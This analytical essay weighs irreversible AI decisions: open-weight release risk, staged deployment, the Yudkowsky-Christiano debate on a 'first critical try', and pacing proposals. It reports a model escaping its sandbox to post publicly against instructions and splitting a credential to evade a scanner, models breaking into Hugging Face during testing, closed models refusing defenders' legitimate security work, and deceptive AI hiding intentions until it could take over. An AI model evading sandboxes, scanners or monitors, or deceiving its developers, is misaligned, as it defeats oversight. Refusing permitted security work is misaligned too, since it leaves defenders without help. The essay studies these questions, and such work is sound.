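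Open models now trail closed ones by months. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model at hacking, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in that field. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a closed model from six months earlier overall, and to one from four months earlier at hacking.

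An open model can add a good deal of risk even if it only matches a closed model, because the closed model may refuse criminals' requests and its developer may close their accounts. It is fairer to compare the open model with the best model that attackers could already use without effective safeguards, which is usually the previous open model.

Even that comparison can mislead if each company compares its model only with the latest release. Within the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, the rival open model Kimi K3 about 32% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3, but the three releases together helped attackers much more than any one company's comparison would show. The teams that gradually became dependent on a feature-flag supplier had the same problem. Companies could measure the total increase by using a fixed baseline, such as the models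 available a year earlier.

Test scores also measure ability rather than damage. In the 41 ExploitBench tasks that the US and UK institutes set, Kimi K3, despite its 32%, never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but a month is a short time and attackers rarely announce which model they used. By the end of October, after many critical software flaws had been disclosed, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. These disclosures don't establish that open models were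 responsible.

### What withholding costs

The added risk has to be weighed against the benefits of open weights. Researchers can examine the model itself, and businesses can adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 variants that developers had made from Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

Open weights can also help with security. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safeguards treated the work as suspicious, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's security requests. Such refusals can hurt defenders who follow the rules more than attackers who are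 willing to break them.

The larger worry is that power will become concentrated. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing this the clearest argument for open models, according to an October 2026 article by Newsroom America. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies. If those companies used their position to entrench themselves, the decision to withhold weights would also become hard to reverse.

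This makes the choice resemble climate policy, where both acting and waiting can close off options. But publishing a model is irreversible immediately, whereas a company that withholds one today can still publish it next month. A two-week delay is unlikely to entrench anyone, but a law that kept open models permanently behind closed ones might, particularly if the gap grew from months to years. AI Frontiers also accepts that the cost of training may leave only a few rich companies able to build the best models, so publishing weights would not by itself prevent concentration.

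### Waiting for a first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander gives a different reason to allow publication for now. He accepts that nobody can control a model after its release, but says governments can still change the rules for later models. In Bezos's terms, which the essay doesn't use, each release is a one-way door, while the policy that permits releases is a two-way door.

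Alexander argues that people resist paying to prevent a disaster, then demand action as soon as a small one happens. Those who worry about AI should therefore use their limited influence on dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He excludes criminal hacking because, although hackers might cause billions of dollars in damage, he thinks governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed.

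Biological weapons are a harder case. Alexander takes comfort from the poor record of past attackers. The median attack in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people would be enough to bring a ban.

Alexander's own strongest objection is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so there may be no attack between the model that doubles their effect and the one that multiplies it by a thousand. As an invented example, if attempts occur at random about once a year and the two models are six months apart, the chance of a warning attack between them is only about 39%. If AI raised the rate to ten attempts a year, the chance would be over 99%. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent, and thinks that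 hacking alone would alarm governments in any case. The reassurance therefore depends largely on how often attacks will be attempted, which nobody knows.

A second difficulty is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation, including any published while the attackers were preparing. The plan works only if those models can't be used to cause a disaster much worse than the one that prompted the ban. The ban would also have to cover companies in China, which Alexander says produces the best open models.

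### Release in stages

A company can widen access to a model step by step, from its own testers to vetted partners and then to API customers, before releasing the weights to anyone who wants them. This is a version of Duke's decision stacking, with reversible steps before the irreversible one. Özcan and colleagues propose basing each model's degree of openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks.

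The early stages are an imperfect trial, because API customers can't modify the model as freely as people who hold the weights. AISI therefore recommends giving outside auditors full access, so that they can retrain the model and look for the worst it could do. These tests have option value only if the company might really decide not to publish, depending on the results.

A fixed delay can still reduce the damage by giving defenders time to fix their systems. Anthropic says its trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI recommended such early access in 2024 and compared it to keeping a newly found software flaw quiet until someone has fixed it. The benefit depends on how fast defenders can work, and two weeks is little time to install fixes across thousands of organisations.

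One company's caution also achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a legal duty to obtain an outside evaluation before release. But if the evaluation is inconclusive, AI Frontiers would allow publication unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk, while Özcan and colleagues would wait for credible evidence that the company can manage the risks. Evidence about a new kind of ability will often be inconclusive, so the choice between these defaults will decide many of the hardest cases.

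## Learning by deployment and decisions that allow no second try

Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer learns something at each stage and can still act on it. As part of its safety work, OpenAI practices what it calls iterative deployment, releasing increasingly capable systems in steps and using what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI doesn't use Bezos's terms, but in effect it treats each step as a two-way door. Its critics expect that one step will be a one-way door and that nobody will survive to learn from it.

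### What tests miss

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, the goal of a public contest. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which was meant to block outside access, and then posted its method publicly. In another task, a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them while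 its program ran.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

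Better tests can narrow the gap, but a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues at OpenAI therefore propose testing new models on real, anonymised conversations that people had with an earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. This is a low-stakes trial of the kind Duke recommends. It can't cover everything, because people rarely give a weaker model tasks that only a stronger one can do.

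### What learning from use assumes

Iterative deployment works if people can see failures, survive them and correct them in time, and if the lessons apply to the next system. OpenAI's account contains evidence on all four conditions.

The failures were visible partly because the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A model that concealed this would have been harder to catch.

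The failures were also minor, though partly by luck. One of the actions that the new safeguards missed in the replay was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. OpenAI rated this as low in severity, but the command did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI quickly closed the public post about the training method, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive records cite it. One of those records came from Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI could withdraw its own model but not the method it had published. That did no harm in a contest about training speed, but instructions for a weapon would have been just as hard to take back.

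The most worrying evidence is about whether lessons from earlier models carry over to later ones. When earlier models met the same kind of restriction, they stayed inside the sandbox because they weren't persistent enough to get out, so their good record was of little use for predicting what a more persistent model would do.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this problem will be fatal. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that some future AI will be capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can't practise on such a system, because a single failure would leave nobody to try again. They have to develop their methods on weaker systems and then rely on those methods in untested conditions. He calls the first attempt with such a system the "first critical try".

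He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. He wrote that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He also accepts that weaker systems can teach developers a great deal, but he doubts whether those lessons will hold, since a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. New problems may appear, and problems that developers thought they had fixed may return.

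Deception makes this worse. Suppose that AI systems, once capable enough, start behaving well only to mislead their developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, about half of all problems will appear after developers can no longer trust what they see.

Yudkowsky also does not think one careful company can solve the problem by holding back. He expects about five other companies to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first one gaining that ability.

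Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, quoted in a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), says that developers must align an AI before it can kill them, and that the alignment must still hold once it can. The supplement compares this to letting a colleague pretend to be dictator of a town and, if he behaves well, making him the real dictator.

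In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky responded to people who hope to fix a system after launching it. NASA had designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth, which made changes to its software two-way doors. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so NASA could not reverse the mistake and lost the lander for good. The example applies to AI developers, who plan to rely on monitoring, retraining and shutdown, all of which a capable system might disable.

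### How much carries over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave one of the best-known replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try, and that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity in an abrupt coup. But he thinks people will learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. He argues that developers will keep training their systems as abilities gradually increase, so their methods will never have to handle a single large jump in ability. He expects that before any AI can easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones will have either caused serious trouble or greatly advanced research, including safety research.

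He also responds to the point about deception, arguing that researchers can study it in advance. If they solve it, they can see the remaining problems, and if they don't, those problems won't affect the outcome.

This only partly defends what AI companies do. Christiano also warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial success won't force them to solve it in time, and a company could deploy many useful models without learning what it needs to know.

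Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, puts more weight on gradual progress. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. If alignment is failing, he thinks people will see larger and larger accidents well before one that kills everybody. He accepts that humanity might explain these accidents away and still end badly, but only after missing many chances rather than one.

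Yudkowsky's essay answers this well. An effort can allow many small corrections and still be a single try overall. The French army could lose a skirmish in 1940 and learn from it, but after France fell, it couldn't fight the campaign again with better defences.

The disagreement is partly factual. A commenter under Barak's post distinguished between X, the level of ability at which deceptive systems can reliably hide their intentions, and Y, the level at which they could take over. If X is well below Y, there will be a period when every model behaves well, whatever it intends. Developers will have caught and studied only deceptive models below X, and will have to hope that the same methods work on more capable ones. Gradual progress will produce models between X and Y, but developers still won't be able to tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones by how they behave.

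Barak finds such a period unlikely because a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and might have to wait for a later model to carry out those intentions. The commenter replied that deceptive systems might be willing to wait if they were allied, and that AI could speed up research so much that people would have little time to study any of these systems.

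Gradual progress can also give little warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that progress may look smooth afterwards, once people know what to measure, but not while it is happening. OpenAI's sandbox is a small example. The models' persistence may have grown steadily, but staff saw one model give up and the next one break out.

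A commenter on *Irretrievability* called the dispute quantitative, because it depends on how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones. Suppose survival requires twenty fixes to carry over, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all twenty hold is then 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%. Safeguards can also back each other up, like Duke's parallel options, but a system that can fool one monitor may fool the others in the same way.

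Nobody has measured these probabilities for a system that could take over. A review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is harsher and argues that their claims can't be tested. Barak similarly complains that no experiment seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, since every result comes from before the first superhuman AI.

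One worried commenter under Barak's post named two results, either of which would shift their expectations, though probably not their overall view. The first was near-zero failure rates on safety tests within a model's abilities, including never deleting a user's code and never lying in its reasoning. The second was a full human understanding of how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. OpenAI's long-running model did not meet the first standard.

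### Which step is the irreversible one

Public debate concentrates on release, which is the right focus if the danger is that criminals will misuse published weights. If the danger is that an AI acts against its developers, the important moment is when a sufficiently capable system first gets the chance to act, through a network connection, a stolen password or a person who trusts its advice. That may happen before release. OpenAI's model reached the public internet while only staff were using it, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

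Training can also be hard to reverse. A finished model does nothing while nobody runs it, and its developer can delete it. But if thieves copy the weights first, the developer has no more control over the copies than over published weights. And once a company has used one model to design a better one, deleting the first doesn't remove its influence on the second or erase what the researchers learned.

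Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed these earlier steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

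Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities. He aims to prevent a chain of AI systems from building their successors without human understanding. Anthropic's promise covers only capabilities research, so staff could still use the model for other work during the 14 days, and OpenAI's model misbehaved during ordinary internal use.

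The table gives median estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time these measures would gain. The estimates come from *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and are all highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
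| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for 14 days assume that Anthropic keeps up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress. Those for 60 to 90 days assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The six-week training delay gains much less because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. It gains a median of two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

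Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can be substantial for Anthropic, which may lose six weeks of its lead, and still give the world only a few more days to prepare.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticised the plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

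The value of waiting also depends on what people learn during the wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models highly informative and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that even the longer waiting period would gain less than half a year. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

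### When nobody is left to correct the mistake

Bezos assumed that a company has to live with its bad Type 1 decisions. Some bad decisions would leave no one alive, and philosophers have asked how much extra weight such decisions deserve.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time.

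In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) adds that humanity can't manage such risks by trial and error, because it has to prevent every one of them without ever having experienced one.

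Part of the argument is that the future could contain an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom adds a reason that doesn't depend on knowing what a good life is. People today may be badly wrong about what is valuable, as earlier generations were, so it is worth preserving the ability to find out and change course. This is option value in the sense of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, applied to humanity instead of the forest. Ord recommends that humanity make itself safe, then reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible with its future.

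In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill extended the argument to lock-in, where people survive but a regime or a set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. He compared history to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. He also argued that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable. If a slave-owning society had made its values permanent, humanity would have survived but could not have corrected one of its worst mistakes.

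The ability to notice and correct mistakes deserves protection, but not every option does. Few people would want to make it easy to bring back slavery, for example. Someone who tried to keep every future open would resemble the players in Shin and Ariely's game, who paid to save doors that were worth nothing to them.

A company or government that used AI to prevent human extinction might cause another irreversible disaster. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that the first developers of a sufficiently powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano objected that the same power would let those developers dictate a new world order.

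### Who will hold the option

Survival has option value only if later people can correct a bad future and choose to do so. Suppose, as another invented example, that the future has a 60% chance of being good, worth 100, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −100. Survival is then worth 20 on average. If people in a bad future have an 80% chance of ending what makes it bad, which would raise its value to 0, survival is worth 52 on average, so the option adds 32.

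But a bad future is likely to be bad because of who controls it. A permanent dictatorship, for example, would not weigh new information neutrally. If the rulers of a bad future have only a 10% chance of correcting it, the option adds just 4. People who rely on option value should therefore ask how likely correction is in the futures that need it most, rather than how wise later generations will be on average. This weakens Bostrom's argument most for those who are pessimistic about the future. It also gives them a reason to protect free debate and elections, which make correction more likely.

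### The price of delay

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had estimated that every second's delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of at least a hundred trillion human lives. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. By his calculation, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

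That figure depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom noted that those who count only people already alive have much more reason to hurry. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) explores that view. It compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence. In many of his models, the best course is to reach the threshold quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

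By a rough calculation, if only people alive today count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies delaying advanced AI by nearly a year and a half, compared with more than ten million years if future people count. About 60 million of the world's more than eight billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean losing about 0.7% of the people alive, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

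The 60- to 90-day rule could pass even this stricter test. If it delayed the benefits of AI by the three and a half to five months that Lifland estimates for white-collar work, it would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half the deaths, half that reduction would be enough. The rule would probably fail the test if researchers learned nothing useful in those months.
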